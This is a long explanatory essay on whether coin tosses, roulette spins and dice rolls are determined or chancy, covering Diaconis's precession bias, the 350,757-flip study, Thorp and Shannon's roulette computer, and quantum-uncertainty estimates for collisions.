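The method fails if the launches are too much alike. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper, and the NPR reporter David Kestenbaum described his finding that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way. Interesting Thing of the Day's *A coin toss* adds that the machine can produce a hundred heads or a hundred tails in a row, depending on which side starts on top. With slightly more or less force, the coin would land on the opposite side every time.

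The machine tosses an ordinary coin under the same physical laws, but its launches vary so little that they all fall inside a single strip, where every launch gives the same result. The frequency of one half therefore depends on both the coin and how it is tossed. Hubert (2021) draws the same conclusion in *Reviving Frequentism*, writing that a machine that repeats its toss exactly gives heads a probability of 100 per cent, and that other values require real variation in how people toss.

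### Does this explain probabilities with probabilities?

The method starts with a spread of launches and derives a frequency of heads from it. If that spread is a probability distribution, the method explains one probability by another and does not derive the frequency from mechanics alone. Hubert counts this circularity among the method's main problems. Shen raises the same objection to his own argument for dice, since its distributions are still "externally imposed in addition to dynamical laws".

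Shen illustrates the problem with a simple deterministic process. It starts with a number between 0 and 1. Each step outputs 0 if the number is below one half and 1 if it isn't, then doubles the number and drops any whole part. Starting from 0.625, this gives 1, 0, 1, followed by zeros forever. The process outputs the binary digits of its starting number, so if the output looks random, that randomness was already in the starting number. By the same reasoning, the laws of motion alone can't explain why coins give heads half the time. The explanation must also include something about how the coins are launched.

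One reply is that the argument needs to assume very little about the launches. It works for almost any spread, as long as neighbouring strips receive similar shares of the launches. This is still an assumption, because Newton's laws allow a person whose launches always happen to fall in heads strips, and the method can't rule that person out.

The philosopher Michael Strevens replaces the assumption with facts about how people toss coins. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, he argues that the arbitrary functions themselves are "of little philosophical use". On his account, as Hubert describes it, facts about frequencies determine the spread of launches, and the physiology of tossing helps to explain why that spread is smooth. Anyone with a fast camera could check this by recording the speed and spin of a thousand tosses. The account explains one frequency by another without circularity,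 and it explains the surprising fact that people with quite different tossing habits all get heads about half the time. But it takes the smooth spread of launches as given, and the frequency of past launches doesn't determine what probability to assign to the next one. In a review of Strevens's earlier book *Bigger than Chaos*, Schwarz objected that Strevens never asked what the initial probabilities were supposed to represent.

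Another reply traces the causes of each launch back through earlier physical events to the initial state of the universe. *From the universe to subsystems* (2016) argues that typical initial states containing coins and people to toss them lead to about half heads, while exceptions are possible but atypical. Hubert builds a theory of probability on this idea. He needs to measure the size of sets of initial states, but only well enough to tell very large sets from very small ones, and many different measures would give the same result. This assumes less than a full probability distribution, but it still assumes that we may disregard a very small set of initial states. The laws of motion don't imply that assumption, and nobody can check it by filming tosses.

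The philosopher Wayne Myrvold avoids the circle by starting with credences and deriving only credences from them. *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (Bonds, Burson and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as saying that physics limits what rational people should agree to believe about the outcome. One person may expect fast launches and another slow ones, but if neither can pin the launch down to within a strip, both end up with a credence of about one half in heads. However, their agreement doesn't explain why the coins themselves land heads half the time.

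*Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) answers the objection by arguing that any theory that evidence can confirm, or that can guide expectations in realistic situations, already includes some way of weighting the possible states of a system. An astronomer who forecasts an eclipse from slightly inexact measurements also assumes that the true state isn't one of the rare ones that would make the forecast wrong. This is a good reason not to hold an explanation of coin tosses to a higher standard than the rest of physics. It shows that we need such a weighting, but not whether the weighting describes the world or our expectations.

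These replies work best as explanations of frequencies. Given a smooth spread of launches, which is a modest fact about how people toss coins, mechanics explains why the frequency of heads is stable and close to one half. None of the replies derives a probability from the laws of motion alone. Bonds and colleagues list several philosophers who think the method provides a foundation for objective probabilities, and one, de Canson, who doubts that its results are objective enough. Whether a frequency explained this way is also a chance is a separate dispute.

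### Wobble favours the starting side

In Keller's model, the coin turns exactly end over end, but a thumb usually also spins the coin about an axis perpendicular to its faces, which makes it wobble. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showed that this wobble, known as precession, makes the coin more likely to land with the same side up as when it was tossed.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains their model with arrows. Imagine an arrow sticking straight out of the face that is on top at the start. A second arrow represents the coin's angular momentum, which sums up how it is rotating and stays fixed during the flight. The face arrow keeps a constant angle *ψ* to the fixed one and travels around it in a circle. Its upward part is

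cos² *ψ* + sin² *ψ* cos *θ*

where *θ* measures how far around the circle it has gone. When this number is positive, the starting side is on top. If *ψ* is 90 degrees, the first term is zero, and the starting side is on top for exactly half of each cycle. At any other angle the first term is positive and shifts the balance towards the starting side. At 60 degrees, for example, the expression becomes 0.25 + 0.75 cos *θ*, which is negative for only 39.2 per cent of the cycle.

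If the moment of the catch is spread evenly over the cycle, the probability *p* that the coin lands as it started equals the share of the cycle that its starting side spends on top. For angles between 45 and 90 degrees, this gives

*p* = ½ + (1/π) arcsin(cot² *ψ*)

| Angle *ψ* | Probability of landing on the starting side |
|---|---|
| 90° (end over end) | 0.500 |
| 85° | 0.502 |
| 80° | 0.510 |
| 60° | 0.608 |
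| below 45° | 1 |

Below 45 degrees, the coin wobbles without turning over. Mahadevan and Yong point out that such a toss can look like a real flip, which would help a cheat.

*Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* notes that a coin doesn't need to be lopsided to favour the side it starts on, and that tossing it harder doesn't remove this bias. On Keller's map, the strips for the two sides become equally wide as speed and spin increase. If the coin wobbles, the strips for the starting side stay wider, however thin all the strips become. A smooth spread of launches still gives a stable frequency, but it is no longer one half.

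Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery filmed 27 tosses with a high-speed camera to find out how much coins wobble when people toss them. From the angles they measured, they predicted that a coin would land on its starting side about 51 per cent of the time.

### Testing the prediction with 350,757 flips

A bias of one percentage point is hard to detect. Su, in *Are Coins Fair*, estimates that it takes about 250,000 tosses to tell 51 per cent from 50 with confidence. Most of the famous earlier experiments don't help, because they recorded only heads and tails. The mathematician John Kerrich, for example, got 5,067 heads in 10,000 tosses, but didn't note which side each toss started from. Two students at Berkeley did control the starting side, and made 20,000 tosses each. Janet Larwood always started with heads up and got heads 10,231 times. Priscilla Ku always started with tails up and got tails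 10,014 times, barely more than half.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people tossed coins of 44 kinds, caught them in the hand and recorded the starting and landing sides, mostly on video. Some tossed for up to 12 hours at "coin flipping marathons". Each person chose the first starting side of a sequence at random, then began every later toss with the side on which the coin had just landed.

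Of the 350,757 tosses, 178,079 landed on the starting side, a share of 0.508. That is about nine standard deviations above the share expected if the true probability were one half. Heads came up 175,421 times, a share of 0.500, and the researchers found moderate evidence that the coins were fair in the usual sense, with no bias towards heads or tails.

The starting side mattered much more for some people than for others. The share of tosses that landed on the starting side ranged from 0.487 to 0.601 across the 48 people, and was below half for ten of them. In a statistical model that allowed for these differences, the average person's share was 0.510, with a standard deviation between people of 0.016. This variation fits the theory, since people presumably differ in how much they make a coin wobble. However, the videos weren't good enough to measure the wobble, so the study confirmed the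 predicted frequency without directly testing its cause.

The bias also faded as people made more tosses. The model's estimated share was 0.515 at the start, and the researchers suggest that around 10,000 tosses, or ten hours of practice, might almost eliminate the bias. People may learn to toss with less wobble, although tiredness or waning attention could also explain the change. The four people with shares above 0.53 each made fewer than 4,000 tosses. Leaving them out lowers the overall share to 0.506, still clearly above one half.

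The participants knew which result the study was looking for, so some could have influenced their tosses. Bartoš and colleagues think this is unlikely but can't rule it out. They also cite an informal replication in which 820 people made ten tosses each and got almost the same share, 0.509. With only 8,200 tosses, that result would be weak evidence by itself.

### What the starting side is worth to a bettor

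Suppose a coin lands on its starting side with probability 0.51. A bettor who sees heads on top before the toss should have a credence of 0.51 in heads, and one who sees tails on top should have 0.49. A bettor who can't see the coin and thinks both starts equally likely should have a credence of 0.5, the average of the two.

A bettor could profit from this small advantage. In an interview for the University of Amsterdam (2023), František Bartoš calculated that someone who knows the starting side and makes a thousand one-dollar bets, each paying two dollars or nothing, would win 19 dollars on average. That figure matches the estimate for an average person. The raw share of 0.508 would give about 15 dollars, and a bettor facing a well-practised tosser might make nothing on average. In a preprint of their study, Bartoš and colleagues compare the 19 dollars with a casino's average profit on similar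 bets, 5 dollars at blackjack against a perfect player and 27 at single-zero roulette. They recommend hiding the starting side when an important decision depends on a toss.

If the tosser picks the coin up as it landed and tosses it again without turning it over, as the participants did in the experiment, anyone who saw the last result knows the next starting side, even if the coin is hidden. Heads and tails still come up equally often in the long run, but each result is slightly more likely than not to repeat the one before.

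Knowing who is tossing would improve the bettor's odds further, and measuring the launch would improve them far more. For the toss at 2.4 metres per second, a bettor who measured the speed and spin to within a tenth of a per cent, and knew that the coin didn't wobble, could be almost certain of tails before it landed.

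## Roulette players who predicted the ball by measuring it

Measuring a coin's launch would give a bettor a large advantage, but few people take bets after a coin is tossed. Casinos do take bets while a roulette ball is moving. The croupier spins the rotor, a heavy wheel with numbered pockets, and sends a ball the opposite way round a sloping track above it. A winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1. European rotors have 37 pockets and American ones 38, so a player who picks numbers blindly loses on average 2.7 per cent of the stake in Europe and 5.3 per cent in America.

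Edward Thorp began to think about beating roulette in 1955, as a physics student in Los Angeles. In *The Mathematics of Gambling*, Thorp (1984) recalls the argument that convinced him it could be done whether or not the wheel was well made. A badly made wheel favours some numbers, which anyone can identify by recording enough spins. A well-made wheel moves regularly, so physics should predict roughly where the ball will stop. Thorp later found that most of the casinos he visited around the world accepted bets until the ball was within a lap or two of dropping, which left time to measure it.

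### Timing the ball and the rotor

Small and Tse (2012) set out the calculation for a level wheel in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*. An observer presses a switch each time the ball passes a mark on the fixed rim and each time the rotor's green zero passes it. The time for one lap gives the speed, and comparing successive laps shows how quickly the ball and rotor are slowing.

While the ball moves fast, it presses against the outer edge of the track. It comes away when its angular speed has fallen to a value *c*, given by

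*c*² = (*g* / *r*) tan *α*

where *g* is the strength of gravity, *r* is the radius of the ball's path and *α* is the slope of the track. Nothing in this formula depends on the croupier, so on a level wheel the ball always leaves the rim at the same speed, however hard the throw. If it is now moving at speed *ω* and slows at a steady rate *a*, it will leave after a time (*ω* − *c*)/*a*. From there it spirals down towards the rotor, and since it always starts this descent at the same speed, the descent always takes about the same time.

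Suppose the ball is making 1.25 turns per second, slows by 0.15 turns per second every second, and leaves the rim when its speed falls to 0.5 turns per second. It stays on the rim for another 5 seconds and makes 4.375 turns. If the descent takes one more second, the ball makes 4.8 turns in all. In those 6 seconds the rotor, turning the other way at 0.25 turns per second, makes 1.5 turns. The ball has moved 6.3 turns relative to the pockets, so it arrives 0.3 of a turn, or about 11 pockets, beyond the one it was passing at the start.

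An observer who mistimes a 0.8-second lap by a hundredth of a second gets the ball's speed wrong by about 1.25 per cent, which in this example shifts the forecast by nearly six pockets. The forecast error grows only in proportion to the measurement error, as it does for Keller's coin.

The rate at which the ball slows can change from day to day. Small and Tse attributed the slowing to rolling friction and found the rate almost constant on their wheel. According to Kucharski (2016), in *The Three Degrees of Ignorance*, the physicist Doyne Farmer, who built a roulette computer with fellow students in the 1970s, found instead that air resistance causes most of the slowing. When Farmer's group set up their calculations in sunshine and fog then rolled in, the ball left the track half a turn earlier than they expected.

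### Deflectors and frets

On its way down, the ball may hit one of several metal deflectors fixed to the slope. Thorp estimated that they have a significant effect in about half of all spins. Some knock the ball straight down into the rotor, while others lengthen its path. The ball then hits the frets, the thin walls between the pockets, which may stop it immediately or throw it several pockets forwards or back. Occasionally the ball bounces out to the edge of the rotor and travels most of a turn before it settles.

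Small and Tse treated this stage as random and did not try to calculate it. Thorp concluded that measuring the orbit can never identify the winning pocket, only a part of the wheel where the ball is more likely to end up. To illustrate, he assigned typical errors of 1.4 pockets to timing the rotor, 5.5 to timing the ball, 7 to the deflectors and 6 to the frets. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, or 10.8 pockets in this case. Perfect timing would reduce the total only to 9.2. To do much better, an observer would have to predict the ball's collisions, which are as hard to calculate as a die's bounces.

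### Thorp and Shannon's computer

In *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer*, Thorp (1998) describes how he and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, turned the idea into a machine. They worked in Shannon's basement from November 1960 to June 1961 with a regulation wheel that cost $1,500. A strobe light flashed whenever they pressed the timing switch, showing how far the ball was from the mark. With practice, they cut their typical timing error from 0.03 seconds to 0.01. Kucharski explains that they measured how long balls of various speeds stayed on the track and compared each new spin with those results, rather than solving equations for the ball's motion.

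The computer had twelve transistors and was the size of a cigarette packet. The observer operated it with switches under their big toes. After the observer had timed the rotor, the computer played a repeating scale of eight tones through a tiny earpiece, one tone for each eighth of the rotor as it passed the mark. The observer then pressed a switch twice to time the ball. The first press made the scale play faster, and the second stopped it. The bettor backed the eighth that matched the last tone.

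The forecasts had a typical error of about 10 pockets, more than a quarter of the wheel, but Thorp still calculated an average profit of about 44 per cent of the stake on the best single number and 43 per cent on the best eighth of the wheel. Any typical error up to about 16 pockets would have given some profit. The two men and their wives tried the computer in Las Vegas in the summer of 1961, betting mostly with ten-cent chips, but the hair-thin wires to the earpiece kept breaking and they never bet seriously. Thorp writes that the casino predictions agreed with the laboratory ones, but he doesn't say how many bets they made or won. The 44 per cent figure is therefore based on laboratory measurements and assumes that the errors followed a bell curve.

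The evidence from other groups is little better. Thorp writes that Farmer's group also reported an expected profit of 44 per cent, while Kucharski puts it at 20 per cent. Equipment failures kept the group from winning much. In 2004 three gamblers won about £1.3 million at the Ritz in London. The Mail & Guardian's *High-tech gamblers to keep fortune* (2004) credited a laser device and reported that police returned the money after a nine-month investigation found nothing illegal. Industry insiders thought the gamblers had more probably timed the wheel with mobile phones. Without a record of the forecasts, nobody outside the trio can tell how much of the win was luck.

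### Small and Tse's 722 spins

Unlike the earlier groups, Small and Tse published a record of forecasts and outcomes, made on a level casino wheel with 37 pockets. In the first test, Small timed 22 spins by hand, predicted which half of the wheel the ball would land in, and was right 13 times. Betting one chip on each of the 18 numbers in the predicted half would have returned 36 chips after each success, for an average profit of 18 per cent (2 × 13/22 − 1), compared with the usual loss of 2.7 per cent.

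That result is weak evidence. With two fewer successes, the profit would have been zero. The paper puts the probability of such a result by luck at under 15 per cent, but a guesser would get 13 or more right about 22 per cent of the time. Small also predicted the exact pocket three times, and a guesser would do at least as well only about 2 per cent of the time.

For the second test, they mounted a camera above the wheel, filmed 700 spins at about 90 frames a second, and recorded how far the ball landed from the predicted pocket. If the forecasts had been no better than chance, each of the 37 possible distances would have come up about 19 times. The ball landed in the predicted pocket about 30 times or more, which is outside the range that luck would produce 99 per cent of the time. It landed unusually rarely in a pocket about a quarter of a turn before the predicted one, which it could reach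 only by bouncing backwards.

For 30 of the 37 distances, however, the count was within the range that luck would produce 90 per cent of the time. Seven counts fell outside it, compared with about four expected from worthless forecasts and about 14 if the errors had followed a bell curve as narrow as the one Thorp reported. The camera test is good evidence that the ball is partly predictable, but the advantage on this wheel looks smaller than Thorp's. Farmer told Inside Science, in *Physics Knowledge Can Tilt the Odds of Roulette* (2012), that he couldn't say whether Small and Tse's system would work, though he was sure that his own group's was better.

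### One spin, three bettors

Suppose three people are considering the same bet while the ball circles an American roulette wheel. The bet is one chip on 17 and one on each of the two nearest pockets on either side. If the ball lands in any of these five pockets, the casino hands back 36 chips.

Ana has just sat down and has measured nothing. She gives the five pockets a probability of 5/38, or 13.2 per cent.

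Ben knows that the wheel is tilted. On such a wheel, the ball tends to leave the rim from one side. Small and Tse report that Thorp considered a tilt of 0.2 degrees sufficient and found it in about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied. The tilt favours a place on the fixed rim, but any number could be passing that place when the ball drops. So Ben also watches the rotor and judges by eye which numbers will be there. Thorp estimated that a player without a computer would make an average profit of 15 per cent on a tilted wheel, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13 pockets. If Ben's forecast centres on 17, he should give the five pockets a combined probability of 15.7 per cent.

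Cleo has timed the ball and the rotor with a computer like Thorp's, and her forecast also centres on 17. Her typical error is 10 pockets, so her probability is 19.8 per cent.

| Bettor | Typical error | Probability of the five pockets | Average result of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no forecast | 13.2% | loses 5.3% |
| Ben | 13 pockets | 15.7% | gains 13% |
| Cleo | 10 pockets | 19.8% | gains 42% |

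All three can be well calibrated, meaning that outcomes they give a certain probability happen that often in the long run. Cleo's forecast centres on 17 in only some spins. When it centres on the opposite side of the wheel, her probability for these five pockets falls to 6.7 per cent. Her probability averages 13.2 per cent over all spins, the same as Ana's. The three numbers are frequencies in different collections of spins, and this spin belongs to all of them.

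If they bet on red instead, Cleo's advantage almost disappears. Eighteen of the 38 pockets are red, and they alternate with the black ones, so an error of 10 pockets spreads her forecast almost evenly over both colours. All three should give red a probability of about 47 per cent, for the same reason that Poincaré's wheel gives stable frequencies whatever the spinner's habits. According to Kucharski, Poincaré recognised that the colour becomes unpredictable much sooner than which half of the wheel the ball will land in.

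### Random to whom, and when

How well players can predict the spin also depends on when they have to bet. Before the launch, Cleo has nothing to time and could only study the croupier's habits. Thorp estimated that, even with the more consistent croupiers, the distance the ball travels varies by about 20 pockets. An error of that size would leave her losing about 4.5 per cent on average, little better than Ana. A casino can therefore defeat the method completely by refusing bets after the launch, which limits what players can know when they bet without changing the wheel or the ball.

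The forecasts show that the ball's orbit follows simple mechanics closely enough to help a bettor, but they do not prove that the outcome is determined. A forecast with a typical error of 10 pockets could succeed just as often if the last few bounces depended partly on something that no earlier state determined. Small and Tse treated the bounces as random for convenience, and their results cannot show whether the bounces are undetermined.

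Calibration also does not show which of the three probabilities is the chance that the ball lands in one of the five pockets. Ana, Ben and Cleo hold their different probabilities at the same moment, so we can't reconcile them by saying that the chance was 5/38 before the launch and changed as the ball slowed. Cleo's number uses the most information, but a fourth bettor who could calculate the effect of the deflectors would have a better one. If the laws of mechanics fix the bounces as well as the orbit, a bettor who knew everything would give the five pockets a probability of exactly 0 or 1. An incompatibilist, who denies that a determined event can have any other chance, would call only that 0 or 1 the chance. A compatibilist has to explain how a less informed number, such as Ana's 5/38, could also describe the world.

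## Whether quantum uncertainty reaches a rolling die

The roulette forecasts could not show whether the laws of mechanics fix a ball's last few bounces, and the same doubt applies to a die. Classical mechanics determines the result at release only if the die has an exact position and velocity at that moment, and on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing has both. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the uncertainty in an object's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum (mass times velocity) is at least *ħ*/2, where *ħ* is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

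For a die, this limit is extremely small. If the position of a 4-gram die is uncertain by the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, its velocity must be uncertain by at least 1.3 × 10⁻²² metres per second. At that speed the die would move less than a tenth of a millimetre in the age of the universe. This uncertainty can affect which face lands up only if the bounces magnify it enormously, which depends on how fast errors grow and how many times the die bounces.

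### How a collision magnifies an error

The motion of a pinball is easier to calculate than that of a die. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that moves without friction between three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 centimetres.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses its centre by a distance *b*. It strikes the disk at an angle *θ*, where *b* = *R* sin *θ*. A second ball, on a parallel line a tiny distance d*b* to one side, hits a slightly different spot, where the disk's surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is d*θ* = d*b*/(*R* cos *θ*). Since each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, the two outgoing paths differ by twice that angle. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the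 next disk, the distance between them is at least

2*L* d*θ* = (2*L*/*R*) × d*b*/cos *θ*

Because cos *θ* is at most 1, the error grows by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5 for these disks. A glancing hit magnifies it more.

Twelve bounces multiply an error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls started an atom's width apart, one could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces. More computing power doesn't help, because the geometry is simple enough to do with a ruler and compass. Better instruments help only a little, because each further bounce requires measuring the starting position five times more precisely. Predicting 8 bounces takes a precision of about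 50 nanometres, and 12 takes less than a tenth of a nanometre.

This limits predictability, but in the classical equations the ball's exact starting state still fixes its whole path, as Heninger acknowledges. His argument that quantum mechanics rules out a more precise starting state needs correcting, because the uncertainty principle allows the position of a heavy ball's centre to be much sharper than the width of an atom. To find out when quantum uncertainty makes a difference, we need to begin with the smallest error the principle allows.

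### Counting collisions from the quantum limit

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, did this for a gas of colliding balls. Each ball has radius *r*, mass *m* and average speed *v*, and travels an average distance *l* between collisions. A ball's sideways position is uncertain by some amount *a*, which makes its sideways momentum uncertain by at least *ħ*/(2*a*). During the flight to the next collision, the uncertainty in momentum turns into a further uncertainty in position. A sharper starting position therefore makes the ball drift less predictably, and there is a best compromise between the two. At that compromise, the uncertainty in how far off-centre the next collision will be is

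Δ*b* = 2√(*ħl*/(*mv*))

Each collision then multiplies the error by 1 + 2*l*/*r*, nearly the same factor as in pinball. The number of collisions after which the error is as large as the ball's radius is

*n* = log(*r*/Δ*b*) / log(1 + 2*l*/*r*)

From then on, quantum uncertainty makes it unclear even which ball takes part in the next collision.

| System | Smallest error (metres) | Growth per collision | Collisions needed |
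|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 70 | 8 |
| Water at body temperature | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.6 | under 1 |
| Air | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | about 4,000 | under 1 |

Billiard balls need far fewer collisions than bumper cars because they travel much further between collisions relative to their size. In air, the error before the first collision is about 18 times the radius of a molecule, so the formula breaks down. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all the randomness in air and water is quantum. They credit D. J. Raymond with finding a similar result for billiards in 1967.

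The same formula gives a better figure for pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at 1 metre per second, its smallest error is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. If that error grows fivefold with each bounce, it becomes larger than a disk after about 22 bounces. Between the twelfth bounce and roughly the twenty-second, someone who could locate the ball only to within an atom's width could not predict its path, even though quantum uncertainty would still be too small to change which disk it hits.

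### An illustrative estimate for a die

Albrecht and Phillips did not apply their formula to dice, which they considered too complicated to work through conclusively. A rough estimate is still possible if we treat a die as a ball. Take a die that weighs 4 grams, is 1.5 centimetres across, moves at 1 metre per second and travels 10 centimetres between bounces. Its smallest error is

2√(1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ × 0.1 / (0.004 × 1)) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

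The error has to grow by a factor of about 70 trillion to reach 0.75 centimetres, half the width of the die. With *r* = 0.75 centimetres, the growth factor per bounce is 1 + 20/0.75, or about 28, so the die needs about 10 bounces. That factor is probably too high for a whole roll, because the hops get shorter as the die loses energy. For a hop of 2 centimetres, the formula gives only about 6.

| Growth per bounce | Bounces needed |
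|---|---|
| 28 (10-centimetre hops) | 10 |
| 9 (the barbell's bounce in the earlier example) | 15 |
| 5 (pinball) | 20 |

Strzalko and colleagues reported that a die thrown from a hand or a cup bounces only a few times. Even if each bounce multiplied the error by 28, the error after five bounces would be less than 2 nanometres. It could change the result only if the die was within about that distance of the dividing line between two faces, which might happen in roughly one throw in a million. Quantum uncertainty in the die's own motion is therefore too small to change the face in almost every ordinary throw.

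This estimate could be off by several bounces in either direction. A bounce on a corner sometimes magnifies an error much more than a collision between balls would, but many bounces leave the upper face unchanged. The estimate also ignores uncertainty in the die's spin.

The largest omission may be the air, whose molecules hit the die unevenly from all sides. The standard theory of Brownian motion implies that in 0.3 seconds these hits push a die of this size off course by a few trillionths of a metre, which is tens of thousands of times larger than the smallest error in the die's own position. If each bounce multiplies that displacement by 28, it takes only 6 or 7 bounces to affect the result. At a factor of 5, it takes about 13. If the motion of the air is quantum in origin, a long, lively roll on a hard table could come close to having an open result at release. A roll with three or four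 bounces would still fall well short, except in very close cases.

### From jittery nerves to a tossed coin

Albrecht and Phillips argue that every successful practical use of probability to describe physical randomness originates in quantum fluctuations. This claim is much broader than saying that quantum uncertainty affects billiards. In their view, giving a coin a one-half probability of landing heads is a convenient way to estimate a quantum probability that would be very hard to calculate directly. Their claim does not cover a scientist's initial confidence in a theory, which they regard as a personal judgement.

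Albrecht and Phillips's main everyday example is a coin toss, where the uncertainty begins in the tosser's body. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond. Neuroscientists have argued that this jitter comes from random changes in the number of open ion channels, the tiny gates in a nerve cell's membrane. The proteins that form these gates move because surrounding water molecules jostle them. According to the collision formula, the motion of those molecules is quantum, so Albrecht and Phillips conclude that the jitter is quantum too.

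They then calculate how a one-millisecond error in the timing of the flip affects the coin. If the hand moves upwards at 5 metres per second and the thumb adds another 5, the error changes the flight time by half a millisecond. A similar error in the catch brings the total to about 0.7 milliseconds. They assume that the thumb strikes the edge of a coin 1 centimetre across, which sets it spinning at 4 × 5/(π × 0.01), or about 640 turns per second. In 0.7 milliseconds, the coin makes 0.45 of a turn, which they round to half a turn, enough to make heads and tails about equally probable.

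Ordinary tosses are slower than this. A coin that left the hand at 10 metres per second would rise about 5 metres, and 640 turns per second is roughly 17 times faster than a typical measured spin of 38. At 38 turns per second, an uncertainty of 0.7 milliseconds is only 0.027 of a turn. Even if the whole millisecond counted at both the flip and the catch, the uncertainty would be just 0.05 of a turn. As calculated earlier, even a spread of a tenth of a turn hardly affects a toss in the middle of a strip. With a spread of 0.027, the jitter could matter in the roughly one toss in nine that lies within that distance of a strip's edge. Physics World's *The quantum coin toss* (2013) reported that a typical coin makes half a turn in about a millisecond, but at 38 turns per second half a turn takes 13 milliseconds.

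The timing argument therefore fails for an ordinary toss, but variation in the thumb's force could still make the result random. Nerves and muscles control how hard the thumb pushes, and for the coin described earlier, a change of less than 3 per cent in spin is enough to flip the result. If random events in the nervous system vary the force enough to change the spin by that much, quantum chance could decide the toss. Albrecht and Phillips did not calculate whether this happens. Doing so would require measuring how much a person's force varies and how much of that variation begins with molecular noise. The same applies to a thrown die.

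### Before the throw and after the release

A random quantum event in one of the thrower's nerves can affect how the thrower moves, and so the die's initial conditions. Once the die has left the hand, those conditions are set, and the nerve can no longer change the result. The result could therefore be undetermined a second before the throw but fully determined at release, provided that quantum events during the roll don't affect it.

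This is easier to accept if chances can change with time, as Lewis holds in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. He imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every branch. Their chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 per cent at the start, 26 per cent at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78 per cent at 11:45. It becomes 100 per cent when they reach the centre at 11:49. Similarly, a six could have a chance of one-sixth before the thrower moves and a chance of 0 or 1 when the die leaves the hand.

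Lewis thought that a coin toss is probably a genuine chance process, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance between the coin and the air. He was less sure that anyone could design a toss with a chance of exactly 50 per cent, and offered radioactive decay as a substitute for readers who doubted it. In 1986 he asked whether quantum chance affects a toss enough to give heads a chance of one-half. This mattered to him because he believed that if a toss is determined, the chance of heads can only be 0 or 1.

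According to Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, the coin-tossing machine that Diaconis commissioned shows that quantum events during the flight do not give each side of a coin a chance of one-half. If they did, the machine could not make a coin land the same way every time.

The machine is strong evidence about the flight, because a hundred heads in a row would be very unlikely if tails had even a 5 per cent chance. A calculation like the one for the die suggests that the true chance of tails is far smaller. Quantum uncertainty in the rotation of an ordinary-sized coin blurs its final angle by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ radians in half a second. There are no bounces to magnify this, so only a toss almost perfectly balanced between two strips could go either way.

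But the machine has no nerves or muscles, so its success doesn't show whether quantum events in a person's body give heads a chance near one-half before a toss by hand. Gallow's answer is convincing for a coin that has already left the hand, but less so for one that somebody is about to toss. The machine doesn't settle the case of a die either, because a die also bounces. For a die, the evidence is a rough comparison between the 10 to 20 bounces that the formula requires and the few that a die makes.

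### Do everyday probabilities need a quantum source?

The philosopher David Papineau told Physics World that Albrecht and Phillips are probably right, and that he doesn't find their conclusion very surprising. He pointed to Geiger counters, in which a single chance event in an atom produces an audible click. But engineers design Geiger counters to amplify such events, and finding out whether dice and coins also amplify them requires calculations like the ones above.

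Albrecht and Phillips accept that a single counterexample would refute their general claim. One candidate is a computer that simulates a gas of perfectly classical balls and is built so well that quantum fluctuations never disturb a step. Probabilities still describe the simulated gas's fluctuations well. They reply that quantum uncertainty enters when someone sets up the starting state, for example through the nerves of the person who chooses the initial number. They respond similarly to the example of bets on the digits of π.

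This reply makes the claim very hard to refute, because almost any random choice has a human being or a warm, noisy object in its history. But it gives the claim less support than it needs, because a quantum event in the history of a starting state doesn't explain why the simulated gas shows the frequencies it does. The rules of the simulation and the spread of starting states explain those frequencies, just as the strips on Keller's map and the spread of launches explain the frequency of heads. The explanation would work equally well if a complicated deterministic process had produced the spread.

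Handfield and Wilson (2014) argue in *Chance and Context* that if everyday chances were useful only because the fundamental laws of physics involve chance, their usefulness would be compelling evidence that those laws are indeterministic. Yet nobody thinks a casino's steady profits show this. Albrecht and Phillips could answer that they have separate evidence for quantum mechanics and claim only that it is in fact the source of the randomness, which the objection does not refute. But they also hold that nobody has ever validated a purely classical probability, and they use this to reject certain probabilities in theories of many universes. That step requires quantum events to be what justifies everyday probabilities, and neither the collision formula nor the coin example establishes this.

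### Does a die have exact initial conditions at all?

The arguments so far use quantum mechanics to limit how exact initial conditions can be. The physicists Nicolas Gisin and Flavio Del Santo argue that exact initial conditions are suspect even in classical physics. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026), which Del Santo co-wrote, summarizes the argument. Classical determinism requires that the equations of motion allow only one future from a given start, and that the start be infinitely precise, with each quantity described by a real number with endless digits. Gisin and Del Santo accept the first assumption but reject the second.

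In *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, Gisin (2018) assumes that a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount of information. Each stored bit takes up some space, and storing too many in one volume would require so much energy that a black hole would form. A few real numbers, such as π, contain only finite information because a short program can produce all their digits, but almost all the others have digits that follow no pattern and that no program can produce. If a marble's position were such a number, a cubic centimetre would contain infinite information. Gisin concludes that real numbers are useful tools but don't represent anything physical.

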